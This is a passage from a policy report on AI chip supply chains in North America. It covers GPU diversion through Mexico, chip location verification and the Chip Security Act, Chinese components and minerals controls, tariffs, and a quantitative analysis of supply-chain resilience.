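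Export filings provide a second check on diversion. A company that sends expensive equipment out of the United States normally has to file an electronic record of the goods, the buyer and the destination. Shipments to Canada are mostly exempt unless they need a license. The filings also don't cover accelerators shipped directly from Taiwan to Mexico, or servers shipped from Mexico to a third country, because neither shipment leaves from the United States.

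Mexico's records could fill part of that gap. Companies in the IMMEX program must keep electronic inventories that match the parts they import temporarily with the goods they export. If a factory imported 7,200 GPUs and exported 99 racks with 72 GPUs each, it would need to account for the other 72. The program exists to protect Mexican tax revenue, but its inventories could also reveal missing GPUs.

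BIS can inspect a foreign buyer before granting a license, to check that the buyer is genuine, or after delivery, to check that the goods are still there. Most accelerators for Mexico need no license, so pre-license inspections rarely apply. Post-delivery inspections depend on a small number of officers at US embassies and consulates, along with agents who travel from the United States. BIS's entire budget was about US$191 million in fiscal 2024, less than 40% of the value of the servers allegedly diverted in those few weeks of 2025. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) draws a similar contrast between the sums involved and the agency's funding.

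Customs cooperation under the USMCA provides limited help. Each country can ask another for information or a check on a company when it suspects a customs offense, but these provisions mainly serve trade among the three members and would be poorly suited to a shipment from Mexico to Southeast Asia. The TPP thresholds exist only in US law, so an officer in Manzanillo who finds a Blackwell server bound for Malaysia may have no Mexican rule under which to stop it.

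Manufacturers have a strong commercial reason to protect truckloads of valuable servers. GPS trackers, escorts and sealed trailers make theft harder, and a US customs program offers faster border crossings to companies that meet its security standards. These measures are much less useful against diversion by a buyer. Theft victims report their losses quickly, but a buyer that sends its own servers to China has a strong reason not to report it.

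### Chips that report their location

Regulators could learn more if accelerators reported where they were after delivery. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), from a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls. The version that has drawn most attention estimates distance from the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted "landmark" server in a known place sends the chip a message over the internet.
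2. The chip signs a reply with a secret key, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip.
3. The landmark server measures the round-trip time and calculates the farthest the chip could be.

Signals travel through fiber-optic cable at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 kilometers of distance:

**Maximum distance in kilometers = round-trip time in milliseconds × 100**

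If a landmark server in Dallas gets a reply from a chip in Querétaro after 30 milliseconds, the chip must be within 3,000 kilometers. This limit is larger than the true distance of about 1,400 kilometers because cables rarely follow a straight line and equipment along the way adds delay. The estimate is rough, but it is enough to show that the chip is not in China, since no part of China is within 9,000 kilometers of Dallas.

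A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but it can only raise suspicion about the others. Several landmark servers can narrow the area where a chip might be, and they work best close to the chip. The need for them is greater in Southeast Asia than in Mexico, since Singapore is only about 2,000 kilometers from the southern tip of China.

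Location also can't show who owns or uses a chip. A Blackwell server in a Chinese-owned data center in Querétaro would pass a location check, and so would one in an American-owned data center next door, although US rules treat the two very differently.

In December 2025, Nvidia announced an optional software service that lets data center owners monitor their GPUs, including where they are. An honest owner could use it to find missing equipment, but a smuggler would not install it. The main purpose of the Chip Security Act is to make location checks compulsory.

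### The Chip Security Act

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The requirement would probably cover GPUs sent from Taiwan to a server factory in Mexico, even if the finished rack then went to Texas.

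The bill would let Commerce choose site inspections or company statements instead of signal timing. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than surprise ones. Rehman has no legal background, but the Manhattan case supports the objection, since the people under investigation knew in advance that Commerce inspectors were coming.

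The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Nvidia seems to have been more confident in private. Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, said Nvidia representatives had told him the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, but its optional software makes Foster's account easier to believe.

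Nvidia has publicly objected that its chips should contain no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. *The Chip Security Act*, a paper by the campaign group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, replies that the bill's text cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that hinders the chip. Its claim that the timing method protects privacy is plausible, because a landmark server needs only the chip's identity and the delay, not the data the chip is processing. But a complete list of chips and their locations would be sensitive, and any new code on a chip gives attackers something else to probe.

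Foreign customers may worry even if the design is sound. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for China. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, however, expects overall sales to rise, because BIS could approve more exports if it could check where the chips went. Whether to approve them would still be a political choice.

In early December 2026, the act was close to becoming law. On December 3, the last committee chair whose approval was needed agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The text, released on December 8, includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The House could vote within days. The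 Senate and the president would also have to approve the bill, and Commerce would then need to write the detailed rules.

In May, the Senate unanimously passed a separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would encourage people to report smuggling, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). Whistleblowers could be especially useful when the suspects include a company's executives, as in the Manhattan case.

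### What assembly plants could add

Assembly plants are a good place to start tracking accelerators because workers there connect and test every one before it leaves. A plant could record each GPU's serial number, its tray and rack, and the data center that ordered the rack. When the rack starts up at its destination, the operator could confirm that the same GPUs are present. The record would be updated after later repairs and replacements.

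Such a registry would be small by industry standards. Even if all US$82.9 billion of Mexico's computer server exports in the first half of 2026 had been racks at US$3 million each, they would have contained about 2 million GPUs. Manufacturers presumably already keep much of this information for warranties and quality control. It would be harder to persuade rival companies to share it with BIS, or at least to answer an investigator's questions about a particular serial number.

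The registry should use the identifier that a machine reads from the chip itself, since whoever attaches a printed label can falsify it. It should also cover failed, returned and scrapped modules, which are easier to lose than a two-tonne rack. Tracking should continue after the rack leaves Ciudad Juárez, or the registry would miss any server that later leaves Texas.

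## Chinese components and critical minerals

Export controls focus on accelerators, the most expensive parts of a rack. The cheaper parts raise different concerns because many of them come from China. A supplier could tamper with a part or keep some control over it after delivery, or the Chinese government could block its export. Measures against tampering can worsen supply, since a ban on Chinese parts immediately causes the shortage that Beijing might cause later.

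### Chinese parts in a server

Chinese companies make few of the chips that do a server's main work, but they make or finish many of the parts around them.

| Part | Where China matters | Digital logic inside? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare circuit boards | China makes more than half of the world's boards, and WUS is a leading supplier for AI servers | No, until a factory mounts chips on them |
| Power supplies | Taiwanese companies such as Delta lead, with some plants in China; Megmeet is a Chinese rival | Usually |
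| Cooling | Envicool is Chinese, and several Taiwanese makers have Chinese plants | In pump and fan controllers, but not in hoses or cold plates |
| Connectors and cables | Luxshare is Chinese, and the American company Amphenol has large plants in China | Rarely |
| Mature-technology chips | Chinese factories make or package many of the basic chips that manage power and signals | Depends on the chip |
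| Optical transceivers | Chinese companies lead the market | Yes |

Mature-technology chips are made with older production processes, typically 28-nanometer or larger. Optical transceivers are plug-in modules that turn electrical signals into light, so that racks can exchange data over fiber-optic cable. The research firm Counterpoint estimates that Chinese companies account for two-thirds of the world's transceivers (Stanciuc, 2026, *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says*). Another research firm, TrendForce, puts China's share at 56%, according to I-Connect007. The two estimates may be compatible if Counterpoint counts by company nationality and TrendForce by factory location, because the largest Chinese makers also have plants in Thailand.

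An American label on a transceiver does not reliably show who made it. The component distributor Fusion Worldwide estimates that two Chinese companies, InnoLight and Eoptolink, supply about 60% of Nvidia's 800-gigabit modules. Fusion benefits when buyers worry about supply, but its estimate fits the market shares.

### The FCC's rule on components

Most electronic devices need authorization from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, before anyone can import or sell them. The FCC does not authorize equipment on its Covered List, which names products that US security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Huawei and ZTE are the best-known companies on the list. The Commerce Department has separate powers over foreign technology, but Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026)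 describes a shift toward using the FCC's list instead.

Until 2026, a company could put a Huawei chip in its own product. The FCC restricted this in July 2026 with *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026). It will now refuse any device that contains "logic-bearing" hardware from a listed company if it would refuse the same kind of device made by that company.

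A part is logic-bearing if it uses digital techniques and timing signals faster than 9,000 pulses a second, a threshold that nearly every digital chip passes. The FCC excludes housings, brackets, simple resistors and capacitors, cables, connectors, plain battery cells and motors without a digital controller. In a server, the definition covers fan control boards and the chip that lets operators manage the machine remotely, but not the cabinet or most of the cabling. A bare circuit board generates no timing signals, so it seems to fall outside the definition, although two Hudson Institute scholars had listed circuit boards among the parts of concern.

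The rule covers only named companies. The FCC considered barring components from any company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction but declined for lack of support in the comments it had received. It also left out software and firmware, the code built into a device. Chinese transceivers therefore escaped the rule, as Lee and Cheng (2026) reported in *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*.

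A plant in Mexico that builds network switches for the US market would have to know who made every digital part in them. The effect on compute racks is less certain, because the FCC applies the rule only to communications equipment. Either way, a contract manufacturer that builds to Nvidia's designs probably uses few parts from Huawei or ZTE. The paperwork could still grow, because the FCC has also asked for comments on requiring hardware bills of materials, which list a product's parts and their makers.

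### The draft ban on transceivers

The FCC is also working on a ban on imports of new models of Chinese optical transceivers, Reuters reported in August in *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (Gulf Times, 2026). Officials wanted to keep Chinese companies from stealing data, installing malware or disrupting service in US data centers. They hoped to publish the measure by the end of 2026, though Reuters' sources said the FCC might change or drop it. By September 2 the FCC had announced nothing, according to Arnold & Porter's *The FCC’s Next Move on Supply Chain Security* (2026).

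Nobody outside the government knows how the ban would define a Chinese transceiver. The definition could depend on the maker's nationality, whether the maker is on the Covered List, or where the factory is. Industry officials told Politico they were anxious about the ban's scope (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear*). The restrictions could also apply to Chinese components and subcomponents in products assembled elsewhere, according to *SECURITY CRACKDOWN*, The Yeshiva World's summary of Reuters reporting.

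The worst ban for Mexico would be one based on factory location. Since December 2025 the FCC has listed drones, consumer routers, power inverters and mobile robots solely because they are "foreign-produced", and Arnold & Porter expects it to treat transceivers the same way. To count as domestic, a product normally has to be made in the United States, and US components must account for more than 65% of its component cost. Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* notes that the threshold will rise to 75% in 2029. Even if an American company had designed it, a transceiver made in Guadalajara would fail this test, just like one made in Suzhou.

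A manufacturer can ask the Defense Department or the Department of Homeland Security for a Conditional Approval. The application must include ownership details, every component's country of origin and a dated plan for making the product in the United States. A Mexican plant would therefore have to plan to move some production out of Mexico to keep its US market.

Models that already have FCC authorization could stay on sale, which would limit the effect on products that change slowly. AI hardware changes nearly every year, so the authorized models would soon be outdated. In the meantime, a server factory in Ciudad Juárez could install authorized models or ship its racks without transceivers, though the data center would then have to find transceivers itself.

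### Chips the federal government won't buy

Separately, Section 5949 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023 bars federal agencies from buying electronic products that contain chips from three Chinese companies, starting December 23, 2027. The companies are SMIC, which makes processors and other logic chips, and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Private data centers can still use these chips.

A Mexican factory that supplies a federal customer will have to keep the banned chips out of the whole machine, including its storage drives and power controllers. It could run separate production lines, but using one parts list for all customers would be simpler and safer, so the ban may also affect what private customers buy. However, the memory shortage gives private buyers a reason to turn to CXMT and YMTC, which are obvious sources of additional supply.

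### Is there evidence of tampering?

There is good evidence that hardware tampering is possible. The FCC's order cites researchers who in 2016 built a processor with a tiny malicious circuit hidden inside. Such a circuit could sit below the operating system, where antivirus software can't detect it, and no software update would remove it.

Public evidence that a Chinese supplier has done this to a data center is much weaker. Fusion Worldwide says no confirmed case of data access through a Chinese transceiver supplier is publicly known. In the most famous allegation, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added small spy chips to the circuit boards of Supermicro servers. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro firmly denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips. In 2025 Reuters reported that US experts had found undocumented communication devices in some Chinese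 solar inverters. This is closer to what officials fear, but the report did not show that anyone had used the devices.

Some of the attacks the FCC cites didn't involve tampered parts. Its order mentions malware that wiped satellite modems in Europe in 2022, but the attackers reached those modems through the operator's network. A modem made entirely in the United States could have had the same weakness. Governments may have better evidence of tampering that they keep secret, and a well-hidden circuit would leave few traces.

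*FCC votes to bar devices with components from Chinese firms* (Ma, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who call the component rule political and poorly supported by evidence. The lack of public cases is a fair argument against a sweeping ban but a weaker one against a narrow rule on programmable parts, because a government can reasonably act before an attack when the damage would be large and hard to detect.

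### Nexperia: 24 days from Beijing to a Mexican factory

The danger of a supply cut is much better documented. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech, makes transistors, diodes and other basic chips, many of which cost a few cents. It fabricates many of them in Europe and has sent about 70% of its European output to China for packaging.

On September 30, 2025, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia, saying it feared that the company's Chinese owner would move technology and production out of Europe. China responded on October 4 by banning exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants, which left finished chips stuck in China.

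Honda stopped production at its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, on October 28, 24 days after the export ban. It also cut output at plants in the United States and Canada. Carmakers have to test and approve each replacement chip, so they could not simply buy similar ones elsewhere. Honda estimated the cost of the shortage at about ¥150 billion (roughly US$1 billion) in operating profit.

The stoppage eased after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on October 30. China exempted exports for civilian use on November 9, and the Dutch government suspended its order ten days later. But the company stayed divided. Its Dutch head office had stopped sending wafers to the Chinese packaging plant in late October, and in February 2026 an Amsterdam court ordered an investigation into how the company had been run.

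Servers need the same kinds of basic chips as cars, so a server plant in Juárez could stop for the same reason. Being close to the customer did not protect Honda's plant in Celaya. A server maker might approve replacement parts faster than a carmaker, whose products have to work for 15 years in heat and vibration. But a rack that is missing a part ties up far more money than an unfinished car.

### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

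China can also restrict the materials that parts are made from. Gallium is used in fast, efficient power chips and some optical components, and germanium is used in fiber-optic cable and infrared lenses. Hart and Funaiole report in *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* that China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium.

China began requiring export licenses for gallium and germanium in 2023. On December 3, 2024, it banned exports of both metals, antimony and superhard materials to the United States under *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2024 No. 46* (2024, translated by CSET). The ban came one day after Washington tightened its controls on chip exports to China. After the Trump–Xi meeting, China suspended the ban until November 27, 2026. In late November it extended the suspension to January 27, 2027, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use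 item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Exports to US military users remain banned.

The suspension did not restore normal trade. China suspended only the 2024 ban and said nothing about the older licensing requirements, although the White House had described the deal as effectively removing all controls imposed since 2023. Hart and Funaiole found that China's exports of unwrought gallium fell 94% in 2025 and had not recovered by spring 2026. The price outside China reached US$1,850 a kilogram in April 2026, more than three times its level at the start of 2025, while the price inside China held steady.

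The world uses less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, which even at that price would cost under US$1.9 billion, about the value of four or five days of Mexico's computer exports to the United States. A high price alone would hardly change the cost of a rack, and the larger risk is that a supplier can't get the metal at all.

The controls may also hinder reshoring. AXT, which makes gallium arsenide wafers in China, reported that it generally got permits to export to Asia and Europe but had received none for the United States. A component factory in Taiwan may therefore be able to buy material that a new factory in Arizona can't. Mexican server plants buy finished power supplies and transceivers, so a gallium shortage would affect them mainly through late deliveries.

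Rare earths are 17 metals used in small, strong magnets, such as those in fans and hard drives, and in some chipmaking equipment. In April 2025 China began requiring licenses to export seven of them, and that requirement still applies, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In October 2025 China added five more and extended its rules to some foreign products containing Chinese rare earths. The October rules called for case-by-case review of exports for making advanced chips, which could have directly affected TSMC and the memory makers.

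China suspended the October measures for a year. It extended the suspension by two months the day before it was due to end, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). The measures also cover industrial diamonds and lithium-battery technology, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). The suspension now ends on January 10, when the wider US-China trade truce also expires. The extension gives companies time to buy extra stock but not to build new facilities.

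### What Canada and Mexico can supply

Canada is the better prospect for the scarce metals. Rio Tinto has extracted gallium at its alumina refinery in Quebec and has planned a demonstration plant that would make up to 3.5 tonnes a year. A possible commercial plant would make 40 tonnes a year, about 4% of world use but roughly twice the gallium metal that US factories consume. The smelter at Trail, British Columbia, recovers germanium and indium as by-products of zinc. A government-owned plant in Saskatoon is meant to make 400 tonnes of rare-earth magnet metals a year, well under 1% of world demand.

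Canada also has a gallium recycler, Neo Performance Materials, which says a shortage of scrap is holding back its growth. Much of that scrap began as Chinese gallium, so recycling extends the supply but still depends partly on China. Hart and Funaiole do not expect new US-backed gallium projects to reach full capacity before mid-2027.

Mexico mines large quantities of more ordinary materials. It produces around 700,000 tonnes of copper a year, which is used in servers and power lines, and about a million tonnes of fluorspar, the raw material for acids used in chipmaking. It is also the world's largest silver producer. But Mexico does not produce gallium on a meaningful scale, and its mines are not a substitute for China's refineries, because for most of these materials refining capacity is scarcer than ore.

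In February 2026 the United States and Mexico agreed on an action plan for critical minerals. It commits them to discuss minimum prices at the border, which would stop cheap Chinese exports from bankrupting new mines and refineries. The United States has had a joint minerals plan with Canada since 2020, but the two governments are now in a trade dispute that extends well beyond minerals. Neither plan commits anyone to deliver a specific amount of metal.

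### Tariffs on Chinese chips and parts

The United States charges a 50% tariff on Chinese chips imported on their own. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative concluded a Section 301 investigation of China's mature-technology chips and added a second tariff, set at zero for 18 months. That rate will rise on June 23, 2027, and the government must announce the new rate at least 30 days before.

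Like the proposed duty on Taiwanese power supplies, the 50% tariff slightly favors assembly abroad. If a board needs US$200 of Chinese power chips, a factory in Texas pays US$100 in duty on them, while a factory in Juárez can put the same chips in a finished server without paying that duty.

Mexico has its own tariffs on Asian goods. On January 1, 2026, it raised duties on 1,463 categories of products from countries with which it has no trade agreement, including China, South Korea, India, Thailand and Taiwan, which is important for server makers. Rates run from 5% to 50%, with most at 35% or less. The main targets are cars, steel, aluminum, plastics, clothing and household goods.

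Chips, boards and compute trays still enter duty-free, but general-purpose metal and plastic parts may not. If a rack contained US$20,000 of such parts taxed at 35%, the duty would be US$7,000, or about 0.2% of the price of a US$3 million rack. Mexico's sectoral programs (PROSEC) can help more than IMMEX because they lower the duty on approved inputs wherever the finished goods go. A manufacturer can also apply for a special permit under Rule 8, or buy from Vietnam or Malaysia, which share a trade pact with Mexico.

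China's commerce ministry opened a trade-barrier investigation into the tariffs in September 2025, while they were still a proposal before the Mexican Congress, and later urged Mexico to reverse course. Retaliation against Mexican exports would have limited effect because Mexico sells relatively little to China. Withholding components would hurt Mexico more, but Chinese suppliers would lose the sales.

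### Should North America exclude Chinese parts?

The best argument for excluding Chinese products is that alternatives rarely appear while those products are cheap and available. Years of Chinese industrial support, for example, pushed other gallium producers out of the market, so when China restricted exports, buyers had almost no other suppliers. A ban on future Chinese transceivers would give other manufacturers a reason to build capacity now, before data centers depend even more on Chinese suppliers.

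The main argument against replacing Chinese transceivers is the time it would take. Counterpoint estimates that Western suppliers would need 12 to 24 months, according to Fusion Worldwide, which adds that the substitutes rely on indium and that China refines about 70% of it. Delay is expensive because even a cheap missing part can leave a whole rack idle. A US$3 million rack that lasts five years loses about US$50,000 of its value for every idle month.

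The choice of test also affects the cost. CCIA (2026) estimates that the FCC's 2026 restrictions could cost US$5.3 billion over five years, or US$7.7 billion with the proposed additions. The Disruptive Competition Project, a CCIA blog, attributes about US$4.4 billion to restrictions based on where a product is made. Even if those figures are too high, CCIA's objection to treating Mexico or Canada like China is sound. A rule against programmable parts from specified companies addresses the tampering risk more directly and doesn't restrict Chinese cabinets, cables and bare boards.

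For parts that can't carry malicious code, stockpiles and second suppliers make more sense than a ban. If a rack needs US$2,000 of basic chips and a plant builds 1,000 racks a month, a three-month stock would cost US$6 million, the price of two racks, and would have lasted through the five-week Nexperia export ban. Transceivers are harder to stockpile because each new generation of hardware needs faster ones, so buyers would do better to approve a supplier outside China for each new model in advance.

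## Whether nearshoring makes AI hardware supply more resilient

Moving server assembly to Mexico has made that stage of production safer from disruption, but the earlier stages are about as vulnerable as before. How much this protects US buyers depends on which stage is disrupted.

### What resilience means

The Yale economist Pinelopi Goldberg (2023) argues that resilience needs a definition before anyone can measure it. She compares resilience to a reed that bends in a storm rather than an oak that breaks. How much resilience to aim for is a separate question, which she considers a value judgment for society.

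The resilience of AI hardware supply can be measured mostly by the share of normal supply that survives a disruption and the time it takes to recover. If server deliveries fall to 60% of normal for ten weeks, buyers lose four weeks' worth of supply, twice what they would lose if deliveries stopped completely for two weeks. Factories with spare capacity can make up some of the loss later.

Concentration is easier to measure than resilience. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures it by summing the squares of all suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier gives an HHI of 10,000, and ten equal suppliers give 1,000. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The index does not measure how likely any supplier is to fail.

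### Counting countries, companies and stages

Taiwan supplied 36% of US server imports in the first half of 2026 and Mexico 34.5%, according to the Banamex figures in Mexico News Daily. That gives:

**HHI = 36² + 34.5² + the squares of the other shares = 2,486 + the rest**

Banamex does not break down the other 29.5%. The HHI would stay close to 2,486 if that share came from many tiny suppliers, and would be 3,357 if one country supplied all of it.

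In 2017 China alone supplied 60.4% of US computer equipment imports, which implies an HHI of at least 3,648. Supply therefore looks less concentrated by country than it was then, though the 2017 figure covers all computer equipment, not just servers.

The improvement may not be real, because supply could be as concentrated as it was in 2017, with two dominant countries instead of one. Taiwan accounts for about 50% of total US imports of processing units and Mexico for 42%, based on Banamex's dollar figures, which would make the HHI at least 4,300.

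The result changes even more with what is counted.

| What is counted | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, by the country that ships them | Taiwan, 36% | 2,486 to 3,357 |
| Servers, by the assembler's home country | Taiwan, 63.6% (illustrative) | At least 4,045 |
| Advanced packaging, by company | TSMC, about 90% | At least 8,100 |
| Leading-edge logic fabrication, by country | Taiwan, 92% | At least 8,464 |

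The second row assumes that Taiwanese companies build everything Taiwan ships and 80% of what Mexico ships. Their actual share of Mexico's shipments is unknown, since Lenovo, Celestica and Flex also assemble there. If it were 100%, the HHI would be at least 4,970.

Counting individual assemblers gives a much lower index value. If six Taiwanese companies split that 63.6% equally, together they would add only about 670 points. A fire at a Foxconn plant would not stop production at Quanta. But these companies share a home government and many suppliers, and they rely on engineers in Taiwan, so counting them separately understates the risk from anything that affects the whole island.

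The 92% estimate for fabrication is old and covers all leading-edge logic chips, not just accelerators. If Arizona eventually made 20% of the accelerators and Taiwan 80%, the HHI by country would fall to 6,800. The HHI by company would still be 10,000, because TSMC would own the factories in both places. The Arizona factories would help after an earthquake in Taiwan, but not if a fault in TSMC's process ruined chips at every site that used it.

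### Taiwan's hidden share of Mexican servers

Import statistics assign a Mexican rack to Mexico even if most of its parts came from Taiwan. A simple formula adds the indirect part:

**Dependence on Taiwan = Taiwan's direct share + (Mexico's share × the Taiwanese part of Mexican servers)**

In the first half of 2026, Mexico's computer server imports from Taiwan equaled about 34% of the value of its computer server exports, according to figures from S&P Global Market Intelligence. Using that ratio as the Taiwanese part:

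36% + (34.5% × 0.34) = about 48%

The ratio leaves out chips and boards that Mexico imports separately. If all of Mexico's imports from Taiwan went into servers, Taiwan's share would be 53% and total dependence about 54%. This assumption overstates dependence because some of those imports go into other products. When trade is growing fast, a half-year's imports also include parts for servers that Mexico has not yet exported, since parts that arrive in June may leave in a rack in July.

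These percentages measure value, which is a poor guide to what happens when supply stops. A rack without accelerators can't do AI work, even if two-thirds of its value is in place. If every Mexican rack needs at least one part that only Taiwan can supply, the Taiwanese share of each rack is effectively 100%, and dependence on Taiwan rises to 70.5%. Much of the remaining 29.5% probably needs the same chips.

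In *Hidden Exposure*, Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023) applied this kind of reasoning to all of US manufacturing. They call the usual measure "face value" exposure because it treats the country that sold an input as the country that made it. Their alternative, "look-through" exposure, also counts suppliers at every earlier stage of the supply chain.

The calculation starts with a table of how much each industry in each country buys from every other. Suppose a Mexican server maker spends 34 cents of each dollar of output on Taiwanese trays, and the tray maker spends 30 cents of each dollar of output on South Korean memory. Each dollar of Mexican server output then contains about 10 cents of South Korean memory that doesn't appear in Mexico's recorded imports from South Korea. Matrix algebra adds up all such links at once.

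Using 2018 OECD data, Baldwin and colleagues found that US carmakers' exposure to Chinese inputs was about four times as high as it looked at face value. *Hidden exposure* (2023), Brookings' summary of the study, reports that China was the most important foreign supplier to more than 90% of US manufacturing sectors. Overall exposure was still modest, since US manufacturers bought more than 80% of their industrial inputs at home.

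The same tables are nearly useless for AI hardware. They put Taiwan's look-through share of the manufactured inputs used by US electronics makers at just 0.4%. The data predate the AI boom and cover whole industries, so a cheap cable and a scarce GPU count only by their price. They also cover only what US factories buy, which leaves out finished servers imported by cloud companies. Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that the method ignores how easily a buyer can switch suppliers, and they conclude that policy should focus on individual products rather than on manufacturing as a whole. Leading accelerators are a good example of a product that needs this separate attention.

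### Why a second assembly site helps only so much

A rack needs fabrication, packaging and assembly, and if any one of them stops, so does the supply of finished racks. Suppose that in a given year fabrication has a 95% chance of avoiding a serious stoppage, packaging 95% and assembly 90%. These numbers are only illustrative. If the stages fail independently of each other, the chance that all three keep running is their product:

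**0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.81**

If a second assembly site also had a 90% chance of running, both sites would be down at once only 1% of the time, so at least one would be running 99% of the time. The table shows the effect of adding second sites one stage at a time.

| Sites | Fabrication | Packaging | Assembly | All three running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for each stage | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
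| Second assembly site | 95% | 95% | 99% | 89% |
| Second packaging site as well | 95% | 99.75% | 99% | 94% |
| Second fabrication site as well | 99.75% | 99.75% | 99% | 98.5% |

The second assembly site raises the total by eight percentage points. But adding more assembly sites could not raise it above 90.25%, the product of the figures for the other two stages.

The weakest assumption here is that failures are independent, because fabrication, packaging and much of the assembly are in Taiwan. Suppose instead that each year there is a 5% chance of a shock that stops all three there, and that each assembly site also has a separate 5% chance of a local failure. With assembly only in Taiwan, the chance of a year without a supply stoppage is about 90%. Adding a site in Mexico raises it to almost 95% by removing nearly all the risk from local assembly failures, but it doesn't reduce the risk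 of a Taiwan-wide shock.

A shock to the whole of Taiwan would still disrupt an Arizona packaging plant that gets its chips from the island, or an Arizona fab that sends its chips there for packaging. North America would need every stage of production to build anything during such a shock, so each new plant is worth much more once the others exist.

The model also assumes that either assembly site could do all the work. But Mexico would have to roughly double its output to replace Taiwan's direct shipments, and its computer factories were already running at 99.4% of capacity at the end of 2025. In normal times, the stage with the least capacity limits output. If packaging lines can supply enough for 100 racks a week and assembly plants can build 120, another assembly plant would not increase output.

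### Four disruptions

The table applies this to four events. Manufacturers do not generally publish how many weeks of parts they hold, so the durations are rough.

| Event | What stops | What continues | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of Taiwan | New leading accelerators, then assembly everywhere | Existing data centers | Until it ends, or years if other plants must take over |
| Closure of the US-Mexico border | Mexican racks and some parts bound for Juárez | Servers from Taiwan and most work in Texas | Probably days or weeks |
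| Power failure in Chihuahua | Up to about 16% of US server imports | Plants in Jalisco and Taiwan | Probably hours or days |
| Loss of duty-free treatment | Nothing at first | All production, possibly at a higher cost | Until a new deal, or a year or more to move assembly |

If Taiwan were blockaded, Mexican plants could finish only the racks for which they already had accelerators. Honda's plant in Celaya kept running for 24 days after China cut off Nexperia's basic chips in 2025. Server plants might not last that long, because accelerators cost far too much to keep in large stocks. At the pace of imports in early 2026, one more month's supply of servers from Taiwan would cost Mexican plants about US$4.7 billion, and the stock would lose value quickly as new models came out.

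If a blockade of Taiwan continued, TSMC's Arizona fab could not replace the lost supply, because the first Arizona plants that might package its dies are not due until 2028. TSMC announced the fab in 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, so replacing most of Taiwan's output would probably take many years.

Data centers would keep running during a blockade, however, whereas gas customers soon run out when supplies are cut. A cloud company could keep five-year-old accelerators in service and ration access to newer ones. The United States would lose growth in computing power long before it lost much of its installed capacity.

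At the average rate of early 2026, Mexico sends the United States about US$2.3 billion of servers a week. Mexico supplied nearly 40% of US server imports in the second quarter. At a 40% share, a four-week border closure would leave buyers short by 1.6 weeks' worth of imported servers, not counting any later shipments to make up the shortfall. Mexican factories would also lose some of their parts, because many containers for Juárez arrive through Los Angeles and Long Beach, according to *Implications of Increasing Mexican Exports of AI Data Servers*. Companies would have to send those parts through a Mexican port or by air.

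A border closure would delay more than servers. Waugh (2026), in *Trade in AI-Related Products*, used a language model to sort detailed US import categories by whether data centers need the goods. The products they need made up 23% of US imports in 2025. According to Axios' *The AI boom's hidden cost* (2026), Mexico is the largest source of these products, with roughly 25%, because it supplies electrical, cooling and networking equipment as well as servers. A data center in Texas that buys every server from Taiwan could still open late if a transformer or cooling unit from Mexico is delayed.

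A long closure of the US-Mexico border is unlikely because it would hurt much of US industry, but shorter blockages do happen. In April 2022 the governor of Texas ordered extra truck inspections that slowed freight for over a week, and protesting Mexican drivers blocked a cargo bridge at Juárez.

The state of Chihuahua accounts for 46% of Mexico's exports of computers and other electronics. If it has the same share of servers, it supplies about 16% of US server imports. In a five-day power failure there, US buyers would lose about 0.2% of a year's server imports. Having several assembly sites helps most in this kind of event, although US buyers would not face this particular risk if the plants had stayed in Asia.

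Factories running at 99.4% of capacity would need more than two years to make up five lost days, unless they added shifts or another region took the work. Plants on opposite sides of the border can also fail together, which makes Fort Worth a weaker backup for Juárez than the distance between them suggests. In February 2021, a winter storm disrupted gas supplies in Texas and caused blackouts both there and in northern Mexico, which burns Texan gas to make electricity.

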